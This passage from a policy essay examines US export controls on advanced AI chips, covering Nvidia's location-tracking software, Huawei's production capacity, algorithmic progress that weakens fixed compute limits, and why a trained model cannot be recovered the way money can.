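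The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, who has designed chips, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put this in writing, but Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. This requirement would be much closer than tracking to the kill switch that Nvidia rejects.

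On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It relies on server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

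Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far. Nvidia's data centre revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025 alone equals the price of about 2.9 million chips at $40,000 each. The new requirement also leaves out American neoclouds and, apparently, businesses that buy servers for their own use, and a front company could claim to be either.

Nvidia has sharply changed its position on smuggling. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026 but testified in that role on 3 December, when he told senators he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Location checks give BIS a tool against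 smuggling that financial regulators have never had, but in late 2026 it is mostly unused.

### Chinese chips

A country that loses its correspondent banks can fall back on couriers, cryptocurrency or another currency, but few listed countries could build a rival to the dollar. China, by contrast, is trying to build a rival to Nvidia, and tighter chip rules give it more reason to do so.

Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 12,500. That is four fifths of an H100, a third of a B200 and less than a tenth of Nvidia's new Rubin. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of these chips in 2026, equivalent to about 475,000 H100s. By May 2026, the US had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, which would provide almost twice as much computing power if they matched the H100.

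In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and Huawei can't make enough chips to compensate. These are forecasts, and actual output may be higher. A Senate bill would require the US government to assess China's chips, factories and computing capacity every year, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

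A company can build a powerful computer from weaker chips if it connects enough of them and has enough electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's system of 384 Ascend chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack but used almost four times as much electricity. Software is another obstacle. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and returned to Nvidia's for training. But in January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips, so the problem can be solved.

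Some people in the industry argue for selling China more chips so that its developers keep depending on American technology. This would slow Huawei down if its production were limited by a shortage of customers. The limit seems more likely to be manufacturing equipment and memory, since US export controls restrict both. In that case, Huawei will sell everything it makes anyway, and American chips will add to China's total. The MATCH Act, another bill that McGuire expects to pass this year, would restrict equipment further by banning exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on chips.

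Chinese chips don't yet undermine the American tiers much, but they could over five or ten years, which makes the tiers less durable than FATF's lists.

### Cheaper training and ageing chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the operations of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, and matched or beat it on many tests. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed halves every six months.

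A fixed limit on computing power therefore permits a better model each year. The November rule's limit of 12 million TPP allows about 1/43 of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The table shows how long better training methods would take to make up the difference.

| Compute needed for the same result halves every | Time until the limit allows the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations | The limit BIS would need after two years to stay equally strict |
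|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2 years 3 months | 0.4 million TPP, about 27 H100s |
| 8 months | 3 years 7 months | 1.5 million TPP, about 95 H100s |
| 14 months | 6 years 4 months | 3.7 million TPP, about 230 H100s |

The slower rates may be more realistic for a company near the limit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the gains they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The switch helped large training runs much more than small ones, and a gain like that happens only once. But both studies cover progress up to 2023, and research may have sped up since.

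Inflation makes the limit for cash reports stricter if regulators leave it unchanged, whereas an unchanged compute limit gradually stops restricting anything important. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to keep revising its threshold. But each reduction would cover more lawful renters, and at a limit of 27 H100s, a provider would be tracing the owners of ordinary start-ups.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Frontier developers also use the better methods and are buying more chips, so a company held to 12 million TPP still falls further behind them. A fixed limit can therefore preserve an American lead for some time, but it only delays a rival trying to train a model that can, for example, help design a weapon.

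Smuggled chips also become outdated faster than laundered money loses value. A launderer who hides $1 million in 2026 will still have most of its value in 2030. A smuggler's H100 already has about a ninth of the TPP of a new Rubin. A Chinese developer that wants to keep up therefore has to find new chips every couple of years, and each purchase gives investigators another chance to catch someone.

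### After the money or the model has gone

Police can sometimes get money back. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop about 3,000 fraudulent payments worth $848 million, and banks froze about two thirds of the money. A bank's late report can still lead investigators to a house or an account they can seize.

Once a company has downloaded a trained model, a late report about the training run cannot help anyone get it back. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 700 gigabytes, which a company can download in an hour and a half over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit a second. The company can then keep copies in several countries. An American court could order a provider to delete its copy, but the order would have no effect on a copy in Shanghai.

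A compute provider has longer than a bank to intervene before a transaction finishes, because a payment clears in seconds or days while a large training run lasts for weeks. If an operator in Johor discovers on day 30 of a 90-day run that its tenant has a barred parent company, it can close the account and deny the tenant the remaining 60 days. The tenant will probably have saved its partly trained model and can resume elsewhere, so it loses more time than work. Tracing owners before the contract starts is therefore more useful in compute than in banking, and seizing assets afterwards is less useful.

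Even a finished model needs chips every time someone uses it. A company that has trained a model abroad can keep it for ever, but to serve 50 million customers the company would need thousands of chips at home or a foreign provider willing to keep renting chips to it.
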